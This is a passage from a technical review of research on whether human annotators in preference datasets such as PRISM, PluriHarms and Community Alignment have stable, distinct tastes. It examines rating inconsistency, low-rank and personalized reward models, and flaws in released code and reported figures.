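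Clustering PRISM's annotators therefore requires a model that generalizes across different messages. For example, it would have to treat one person's choice of a short answer about running and another's choice of a short answer about religion as possible signs of the same taste. The groups then depend on which features of the replies the model uses, as well as on what people chose.

### Value profiles and written principles

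Sorensen and colleagues can make such comparisons with their value profiles because a language model reads the text of each reply. For PRISM, they used only the opening message of each conversation and compared the highest-scoring reply with the runner-up. This gave about 8,000 choices from 1,400 people, an average of fewer than six per person.

For a person who made six choices, between two and four were available for writing the profile, three on average. This is too few to assign people to types reliably. If two types were equally common, and one chose the simpler reply 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, assigning people based on three choices would put 35 percent of them in the wrong type.

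Showing the decoder some of a person's earlier choices improved its predictions for PRISM, but less clearly than for the larger datasets, and the error bars were wide. This is weak evidence that PRISM annotators have tastes that carry over from one conversation to another. Sorensen and colleagues found clusters that contrast people who appreciate simplicity with those who appreciate "nuanced and comprehensive answers". That is a plausible difference in taste, but the results are too noisy to show that the clusters predict anything, let alone that they are distinct types.

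Individual profiles do not divide neatly this way either. The paper prints ten random PRISM profiles. At least three describe a person who likes both completeness and conciseness, and six list neutrality. One profile describes a person's choice about a smoking ban as a preference for reply B, and later describes a choice on the same question as a preference for reply A. With so few choices to read, the encoder may often be describing what people generally want from a chatbot.

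In another test, Gemini had to match the decoder's predictions for two different profiles to the correct profiles. It was right 80 percent of the time for PRISM and 90 to 96 percent for the other datasets. This shows that the decoder usually responds to a profile in a way that makes sense, but not that the profile describes the annotator correctly.

Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) also summarizes preferences in words. A language model reads a set of choices and writes a short list of principles that might explain them.

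Some principles would seem to fit a few dozen choices by chance, so a researcher would have to test them on held-out pairs. A principle unrelated to anyone's taste would agree with at least 20 of 30 choices about 5 percent of the time. If a language model proposed a hundred such principles, about five would appear to fit this well. Applying the method separately to groups defined by region could describe how they differ, but it could not discover groups in people's behaviour.

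### Scores for the same reply

If annotators score the same reply differently each time, clusters based on a few scores will partly reflect chance. To look for such changes, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same annotator and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that 136 of 683 pairs, or 20 percent, were inconsistent.

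This rate does not measure how often annotators changed their minds. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different replies and may have liked one better.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with the 20 percent. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold counts 43,933 pairs, of which 55 percent were inconsistent. The paper also gives a median inconsistency rate of 56 percent per annotator, close to the result for this larger set. By a rough calculation, PRISM contains about 60,000 pairs in which one person scored two different replies to the same message. If the larger set consists mostly of these, the 55 percent mainly reflects how often people preferred one reply to another.

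The best evidence that ratings change on repetition comes from the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The two scores in a pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator wrote "Hello", received a friendly offer of help, and gave this same exchange scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four categories. Two of these are non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them, and constructed preferences, which are formed on the spot. For example, one person rated the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

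Measurement artifacts come from problems with the task, such as annotators not reading carefully. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the question. The last category, genuine but unsettled preferences, contains only one pair.

| Content of the exchange | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
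| Generic, such as greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A task, such as writing a story | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

All 44 pairs are in the table because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table does not show that 57 percent of preference data, or even of inconsistent preference data, consists of non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so the 44 could be most of the exact repeats in PRISM or a small fraction. They acknowledge that their selection cannot show how common each category is among consistent answers.

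The repeats also don't represent PRISM as a whole. More than half are generic or factual, and only four concern values, although Kirk and colleagues asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversial subjects. Someone who rates greetings inconsistently may still have firm views on how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

The close match between content and category is less informative than it looks, because the coding guidelines made a strong association likely from the start. They list generic or factual content as a typical sign of a non-attitude, and subjective, value-laden or task-based content as a typical sign of a constructed preference, though the researchers used judgment in applying them.

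Some of the repeats may have been rated on the same occasion. In one of the 44 pairs, an annotator thanked the model for its helpful advice and gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which mentioned tips about investing. The model probably produced the same text for both candidate replies to a later message in a conversation, and the annotator scored them side by side. It is unlikely that the annotator sent the same message in two conversations and got the same answer word for word.

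Some of the rating changes may also come from the slider. A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, although the slider did not display numbers. If the slider started in the middle, some annotators may have moved it for one of two identical replies and left it alone for the other. The scores would then differ even though the annotator's opinion had not changed. Researchers could check this by separating repeats within a single turn from repeats in different conversations.

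### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

All 100 PluriHarms annotators rated the same prompts for harmfulness, which makes the comparison cleaner in one respect. The dataset has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs, three of which they considered the same request in different words. The table shows how far apart individual annotators' two ratings of a pair were.

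| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Up to 15 points apart | 16–30 points apart | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 14% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 18% | 24% |

Annotators were most consistent on the harmless questions about executives, where nearly everyone gave ratings near the bottom of the scale. They were much less consistent on the app and the reactor. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0.

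Ratings were less consistent for the reactor and the app, but in different ways. For the reactor, the average rating was about 15 points higher for the prompt that mentioned ignoring alarms. Annotators evidently tended to find that wording more harmful, and some may have thought it described a more dangerous act. For the app, the averages were almost equal, but more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, so some must have gone up and others down. A single rating of such a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a person compares with other annotators.

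Across all seven pairs, 36 percent of ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in four of the pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to receive a higher rating, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 8 percent of cases on these four pairs, annotators rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. But a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was more harmful, and some annotators may have disagreed with those judgments.

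### Inconsistency and milder ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured the variance of the annotator's ratings within each theme. They then divided this by the variance expected if the ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 0 means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme almost alike, and a ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference.

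Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge harm more permissively, so a simple average gives their ratings too much weight.

But the ratio can be high even if someone never contradicts themselves, because prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose a strict annotator and a tolerant one each rate five prompts about self-harm, from mild to severe, and five harmless prompts. Both rate every harmless prompt 0. The strict annotator rates the self-harm prompts 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the tolerant annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100. The ratio for self-harm is about 0.01 for the strict annotator and 0.95 for the tolerant one.

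Each person in this example could repeat their own ratings exactly on a retest. The strict annotator looks more consistent because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary. The correlation in PluriHarms may therefore come partly from differences in strictness, like those that separated the two DICES clusters.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority judgment for 18.6 percent of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, which drew five annotators at a time, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (11 percent) when all five had low ratios and for 11 prompts (7 percent) when all five had high ratios. Together these make up 18.7 percent, which suggests that the abstract's figure may add the results of two opposite filters.

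Ghafouri and colleagues found no personal characteristic that predicted the ratio at the 5 percent significance level. They tested race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, experience of toxic content and several psychological measures. With only 97 annotators, they could not rule out small effects. The theme of the prompts accounted for about half of the variance in the ratios, while lasting differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth.

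The annotators' average ratios varied continuously, without separate peaks for reliable and unreliable people. This is some evidence against a distinct group of careless annotators that someone fitting a mixture model might mistake for a type. It doesn't help much in deciding whether there are types with different values, because people with opposite values can have the same ratio.

### Inattention and richer noise models

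Inattention could explain many of the inconsistencies. Annotators might move a slider without thinking, or skim two replies and not notice that they are identical. However, Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear cases. They add that the inconsistencies depend on a prompt's wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

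The first reply is stronger than the second. People may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about politics, so inattention would also vary with content. In the exact repeats, most of which were trivial exchanges, it is difficult to tell someone who had no preference from someone who did not bother to express one. The distinction may not matter much for training a reward model, since neither score contains useful information.

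Another objection is that existing models can already handle unreliable answers. A Bradley-Terry model can include a separate noise level for each annotator, and other models can allow for items that produce less reliable judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models, but argue that different causes of inconsistency call for different responses. A developer should discard non-attitudes, redesign a confusing task and interpret constructed preferences with caution. The developer cannot tell from a single noise parameter which of these is needed.

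They also accept that inconsistent choices can reveal a weak preference. If someone chooses the same kind of reply in 75 percent of contexts, training a model on those choices can be reasonable. They object to treating this person like someone who has no preference, or like someone whose choices depend on the order of the replies.

This is a good argument for collecting better data, but their claim that standard noise models cannot handle the bias towards permissive ratings is weaker. A model could give each annotator one parameter for strictness and another for noise. If the bias comes partly from the scale's upper limit, the model could account for that too. The model would still need repeated judgments to estimate the noise accurately.

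Random rating errors make groups of annotators harder to detect, but consistent rating habits can create groups unrelated to taste. For example, if some people always leave the slider in the middle for replies they do not care about, an algorithm could put them in a separate cluster.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of the items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each person to measure individual consistency. In their example, repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The average PRISM annotator scored about 46 replies, so repeating 5 to 8 percent would give only two to four repeats per person. Across 1,500 people, this would give a good estimate of average consistency, but it would not show which annotators have stable preferences.

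## Reward models fitted to individual annotators

Researchers can test for stable types without first sorting annotators into groups. If annotators belong to such types, a reward model that takes account of who is judging should predict new choices better than one that treats everyone alike. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare the best accuracy each kind of model could reach on a pair of replies. If p is an annotator's chance of preferring the first reply, then

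best shared accuracy = max(average p, 1 − average p)

best personal accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

Fitting a reward model to an individual annotator never lowers its accuracy for that annotator. But a gain would not show that annotators fall into types, because accuracy can rise almost as much when tastes vary continuously.

The lack of a gain is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. Annotators may rarely disagree about which reply is better, so knowing who is judging adds little to accuracy. Or they may disagree, but the model could not learn who prefers which reply.

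### Low-rank reward models

A reward model trained on one person's few dozen choices would mostly fit chance. Low-rank reward models avoid this by letting all annotators share a few reward functions and estimating only how much weight each person gives to each function. One such method is LoRe (low-rank reward modeling), which Bose and colleagues published in 2025. It uses a pretrained reward model to turn each prompt and reply into an embedding e, a long list of numbers. Training then finds K directions, v₁ to v_K, in the space of embeddings. The reward for annotator i is

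rᵢ = wᵢ₁(v₁ · e) + wᵢ₂(v₂ · e) + … + wᵢ_K(v_K · e)

where v · e multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds up the results. In LoRe, an annotator's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

A mixture reward model is the special case in which every annotator puts a weight of 1 on one direction and 0 on the others. Suppose there are two directions, one that rates the blunt reply 2 higher than the cautious reply and one that does the reverse. An annotator with weights of 1 and 0 chooses the blunt reply 88 percent of the time. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the difference in reward is 1 and the rate is 73 percent, and with equal weights the rate is 50 percent. The same formula can therefore describe either two distinct types of annotator or a continuum between them. Mixture models are usually fitted by expectation-maximization, but here each person's weights can be estimated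 directly.

Other low-rank models allow any weights, including negative ones. This matters most when there is only one direction. LoRe's restriction would then give everyone the same reward function, whereas negative weights would allow two people to have exactly opposite tastes. With unrestricted weights, however, the individual directions have no fixed meaning, because a different set of directions with adjusted weights can give each annotator the same rewards as before. Researchers could still look for clusters in people's overall reward functions, but they could not interpret the K directions as K types.

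### Separating shared and personal preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide each annotator's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ

Training minimizes the total Bradley-Terry penalty over all comparisons, plus separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts of the reward. Setting every personal term δᵢ to 0 after training leaves a single reward model for the whole population. The difference in held-out accuracy between the full model and this one measures how much the personal terms contribute.

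Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to PRISM and Community Alignment. They took embeddings of 4,096 numbers from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that they left unchanged. For Community Alignment, they used 200 annotators who had judged replies in English and given at least 50 usable comparisons, with a median of 225 per person. They used 60 percent of the comparisons for training, 20 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing.

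These 225 comparisons are less informative than 225 separate choices would be. Annotators chose the best of four replies, and each choice yields three pairs, matching the chosen reply with each of the others. The comparisons therefore probably come from about 75 choices, about 45 of them in the training data.

The shared part of the model learned something useful. The pretrained reward model predicted 64 percent of the held-out comparisons correctly, and the new model 67 percent. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across runs with different numbers of directions and random seeds. That is about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the personal terms raised or lowered accuracy, but the change is negligible either way.)

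The penalty on personal terms could have suppressed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and none produced a gain. The personal terms also did not help when the analysis included only the 141 annotators with at least 200 comparisons, or only the 37 with at least 250.

In the version with a single direction, a negative weight reverses all of an annotator's predicted choices. Only 13 of 1,000 weights were negative (200 annotators in each of five runs). If Community Alignment contained two large groups with opposite tastes in general, many more weights should have been negative.

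In another test, the model learned its directions and shared weights from 140 annotators. It then estimated personal weights for 60 new people, using 5 to 50 comparisons from each.

| Comparisons from each new annotator | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy with personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
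| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared weights worked about as well for new people as for those in the training data. Personal weights never improved on them, and personal weights fitted to five or ten comparisons probably captured chance variation in people's choices.

PRISM had far fewer judgments per person. The analysis covered 1,029 annotators with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether a direction fitted to an annotator's own choices predicted that person's other choices better than a direction fitted to someone else's. The average advantage was about zero. They give no error bars for this figure, so the null result is less precise for PRISM than for Community Alignment.

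### Could the method have found groups?

A null result means little if the method would have missed real differences, so Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data. They chose a direction in embedding space, either at random or to represent a quality such as confidence or fluency. In each comparison, they replaced the difference between the two replies along that direction with a fixed one, which favoured the chosen reply for one group and the rejected reply for the other. Each annotator had 15 comparisons.

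The table shows the results for a random direction. The strength of the planted taste is the size of the added difference divided by the median distance between two replies' embeddings.

| Strength of planted taste | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of directions fitted to each person | Accuracy of one direction for everyone | Annotators matched to the right group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 54% | 57% | 56% |
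| 0.5 | 83% | 88% | 57% | 99% |
| 4 | 83% | 90% | 53% | 100% |

The results for confidence and fluency were similar. Fifteen comparisons per person can therefore reveal two groups if their tastes are strong and opposed enough. This is good evidence that PRISM does not contain two groups as distinct as the planted ones, at least in ways the embeddings capture.

But the planted tastes were very strong. If the differences between replies were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total distance. A planted difference of half the total distance would be 32 times as large. Real embeddings are not this uniform, so the figure is only a rough guide. The experiment tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so it does not show how weak a taste the method can detect.

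A second control used 60 synthetic annotators, each with likes and dislikes among ten qualities. Claude wrote 1,200 replies to 60 prompts, and the annotators all judged the same pool of replies, so the model could not succeed merely by recognizing which annotator a reply had been written for. A single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52 percent of held-out choices, while directions fitted to each annotator predicted 91 percent.

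This population may also have been easier to model than a real one. Its annotators never guessed, and the dataset left out pairs of responses that they liked almost equally. With one shared direction and a positive or negative weight for each annotator, the model already reached 89 percent accuracy, so most of the synthetic disagreement was close to a conflict between two opposite tastes. Even so, the model matched only about half of the annotators to their own planted tastes rather than someone else's.

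Both controls also defined the tastes as directions in the embeddings, so they show only that the method can find differences the embeddings represent. Real people may disagree about things the embeddings don't represent.

### Errors in LoRe's released code

LoRe did worse than the pretrained reward model on Community Alignment, by about three percentage points when it had five or more directions. It predicted 99.5 percent of the training comparisons correctly but only 61 percent of the held-out ones, which suggests it had memorized its training data. Bose and colleagues had published higher accuracies, and Eldagla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to an error in LoRe's released code.

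The code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas that the chosen replies lacked. A reward model could therefore pick the preferred reply by its formatting, without learning anything about the annotator's taste. The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing did not expose it.

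Eldagla and colleagues obtained a held-out accuracy of about 98 percent with the original formatting, but only about 59 percent when they formatted both replies the same way, which is no better than the pretrained reward model. The 98 percent comes from their run of the released code, and they do not say that Bose and colleagues published this number. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the formatting error affected the published accuracies.

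They also found that the code took its reference direction from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the layer that produces the reward. This affected both the baseline and the penalty meant to keep LoRe close to the pretrained reward model. LoRe's published gains are therefore weak evidence of personal tastes unless they reappear with the corrected code. The formatting error does not make the formula wrong, and LoRe did well on the synthetic annotators once it had two or more directions.

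### PRISM annotators return after two years

In 2025, 530 of the original PRISM annotators returned to compare language models, including one tuned to their own earlier choices. For this experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on everyone's PRISM choices without their identities. The other was trained on the same choices but also received a short embedding for each annotator. Each embedding is a weighted combination of components that all annotators share, so this method applies the low-rank idea to the language model itself.

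Each annotator also tried the original Llama model and a model whose instructions described that annotator. They wrote an opening message, chose the best of four replies, and then talked with all four models without knowing which was which. They did this once for each of four kinds of conversation.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Tuned to the annotator's own choices | 31.8% |
| Tuned to everyone's choices | 28.5% |
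| Original Llama | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the annotator | 17.7% |

This gain was measured by which replies real people preferred, but it is small. When annotators chose one of the two tuned models, they picked the personal one about 53 percent of the time, which fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After the full conversations, they did not rank the personal model first significantly more often than the pooled one (p = 0.31), but they did rate it significantly higher, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

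Even this small advantage may not come from learning personal tastes, because the two models also had different training objectives and the personal one had extra parameters. None of the four models was given another annotator's embedding, a test that would have shown whether it mattered whose preferences the model had learned. As with Community Alignment, the models clearly benefited from learning what annotators have in common but gained little from learning how they differ.

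Changes of mind over two years probably did not hide a larger effect, since 92 percent of the annotators agreed that the 2023 description of their ideal model still reflected their preferences. Unreliable judgments could have hidden one. Annotators' highest-rated conversation was also the one they ranked first only 69 percent of the time, although they gave both judgments in the same session. No personal model could predict choices perfectly if people vary this much within a few minutes.

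### Gains in predicting scores and firmness

Personal models can predict people's scores much better without predicting their choices any better. Raj used the same pretrained reward for everyone in PRISM and converted it into each annotator's score with two personal numbers:

score = αᵢ × reward + βᵢ + error

Here βᵢ raises or lowers all of an annotator's scores, and αᵢ determines how far apart they are. Suppose two replies have rewards of 1 and 2. An annotator with α = 20 and β = 40 would score them 60 and 80, while one with α = 10 and β = 20 would score them 30 and 40, though both prefer the second reply.

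An estimate from a few scores can be far off, so the method moves each person's α and β towards the population average. An annotator's own estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between annotators and V is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. Someone with few scores therefore ends up closer to the average.

This reduced the typical error in predicting PRISM scores from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale, or by 8.6 percent. The reduction was 7.6 percent when the test used each person's later scores. Correcting only β, the general level of a person's scores, reduced the error by 7.5 percent. The overall reduction on PluriHarms was similar, at 9.7 percent.

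Accuracy in predicting which of two replies people preferred stayed at 68.34 percent. α was positive for all but one of the 1,394 annotators, so it almost never changed the order of two replies. The gain therefore reflects how people use the scale and, like strictness in DICES, disappears when two replies are compared.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel the comparisons and then trained new language models. These predicted the choices of people outside the training data more accurately, one by 9 points and another by 13. This is not evidence of personal tastes either. The correction keeps the shared model's order for nearly every annotator, so if the relabeling compared replies rated by the same person, it mostly replaced people's own choices with the shared model's, which would remove both individual differences and random errors from the labels.

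Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model how firmly people choose. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes the same firmness everywhere. In MixDPO, a multiplier β varies from one comparison to another:

P(A over B) = average over β of 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here β measures firmness and is unrelated to the β in the previous method. It is positive, so the reply with the higher shared reward is always the more probable choice. The method does not use annotator identifiers, and its training cannot separate differences in firmness between people from differences between items.

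On PRISM, one variant of MixDPO raised a language model's win rate from 51.1 to 62.3 percent. GPT-4-Turbo decided the wins by comparing the model's replies with those of the same model without preference training, so the gain does not measure how well MixDPO predicts individual people's preferences. The same variant lowered the win rate on Anthropic's HH data from 69.3 to 58.2 percent, although another variant raised it slightly.

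The estimated variation in firmness tended to be greater for PRISM and Community Alignment than for HH. Imai and colleagues interpret this variation as a measure of how much preferences differ within each dataset. The greater variation could equally arise because the comparisons vary more in difficulty, even if all annotators had the same tastes.

### Gains with simulated annotators

The largest gains come from simulated annotators. Barreto and colleagues created annotators who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a reply, such as its length or the number of adverbs. Their model learned a set of reward features from some of these annotators, and then needed only ten choices from a new annotator to predict that annotator's other choices with about 70 percent accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples, did no better than chance.

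The result shows that a personal reward model can work well even when people don't fall into a few types. Thirteen likes or dislikes give 8,192 possible combinations, and in the most varied population every combination was equally common. A mixture model with a few types would describe these people poorly, but a low-rank model can describe them by their weights on shared features.

To make the test more realistic, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated annotators with public reward models trained on human choices. They used eight models for one dataset and ten for another, and tried to predict the choices of a model they had left out. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each of these models represents the pooled preferences of many people. The experiment also kept only items on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, so the gain depends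 partly on selecting contested items.

For a fixed number of judgments, their bound on the error for new people is lowest when each judgment comes from a different annotator, because collecting more judgments per person cannot remove the uncertainty from sampling too few people. This design suits learning about a population, but not testing whether people have stable tastes, which requires several judgments from each person.

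Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also express each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions. Their method needs several people to judge the same pair of replies, which PRISM does not provide. They therefore had a language model play the PRISM annotators and add about 50 judgments per prompt. On this extended dataset, the method needed only a few answers from a new simulated annotator to clearly outperform a single reward model for everyone. The gain shows that the language model gave the people it played consistent tastes, which the real annotators may not have had.

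PRISM-X gives a reason for caution about such simulations. GPT-4o played each returning annotator, using the person's demographics and written preferences. Shown the same four conversations, it identified the annotator's favourite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. It reproduced the overall popularity of the four models much better than individual rankings, but it put the pooled model ahead of the personal one, which had narrowly led among the annotators.

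Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. The method learned each volunteer's preferences from 15 choices. The volunteers then compared personalized replies with GPT-4o's default replies on 15 more prompts, and preferred the personalized reply 67 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. But the experiment did not compare personal rewards with a shared one. If most volunteers liked more detail than GPT-4o gave by default, one reward function for everyone could have produced the same result. Length had a strong effect in PRISM-X, where each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that annotators chose an opening reply by 1.57.

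### What shared reward models learn about annotators

Even a reward model without annotator identifiers can learn something about the people in its training data, since their prompts and choices may give clues to who they are. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and on 25 of Community Alignment. Each comparison was in the training data 20 times and held out five times. They measured memorization as

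probability given to the chosen reply when in training − probability when held out

They then estimated which features of the replies and annotators best predicted this difference. In PRISM, the annotators' characteristics were modestly predictive, and the most important feature was which of the 21 language models had written each reply. The reward models had evidently learned to recognize the style of certain language models and give it higher scores.

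Annotators' characteristics mattered more in Community Alignment, mainly because the reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. This group may have different preferences, but nearly all its members joined in a second round of recruitment, so differences between the rounds could also explain the result. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and the other annotators.

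The finding suggests that a single reward function may serve some annotators less well than others. The study did not measure any gain from personal reward models, because all its models were shared. Researchers could investigate whether the group has distinctive tastes by testing whether a reward model trained on half of its members improves predictions for the other half, and by comparing people of similar education from both rounds of recruitment.

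### Differences that the null result could miss

The null result from Eldagla and colleagues is the most direct evidence here on whether personal reward functions predict real people's choices, and it counts strongly against broad, opposed types of annotator in Community Alignment. Suppose two equal groups had opposite preferences on every comparison, but members of each chose the reply their group favoured only 55 percent of the time. After 45 choices per annotator, an ideal model that already knew each group's preferences would put about three quarters of annotators in the right group and predict choices 2.5 percentage points more accurately than a shared model. The actual method must also learn those preferences, so it would gain less, but the observed change was below a tenth of a point.

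Types that appear only on certain topics are much harder to detect. Suppose two equal groups hold opposite views on immigration, each chooses its own side's reply 80 percent of the time, and one choice in 50 concerns immigration. Annotators with 45 choices in the training data would have judged about one such question on average, and two in five would have judged none. An ideal model would gain only about 0.2 points overall, roughly the standard deviation between runs. These groups could matter a great deal to someone asking about immigration without noticeably changing the average accuracy.

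The result also depends on one embedding model, which had been trained on pooled preferences and may have kept little information about what divides people. Barreto and colleagues found evidence of this problem in simulations. A reward model trained without distinguishing between annotators did no better than the shared model when they adjusted only its final layer to each person. Learning the features from identified annotators worked much better. Eldagla and colleagues learned their shared directions from identified annotators, but those directions could only combine the numbers already in the embedding. Personal tastes would also be hard to detect with any embedding if the candidate responses hardly differed in the qualities people disagree about.

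The paper is a recent preprint, and some of its figures vary more than its error bars suggest. The shared direction's accuracy on Community Alignment is about 67 percent in the main experiment but 70.5 percent in a separate fit to the same 200 annotators. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these data. A replication could use several embedding models, including one trained with annotator identifiers, and plant much weaker tastes to find where the method stops detecting them. It could also report accuracy separately for each topic and score the predicted probabilities.
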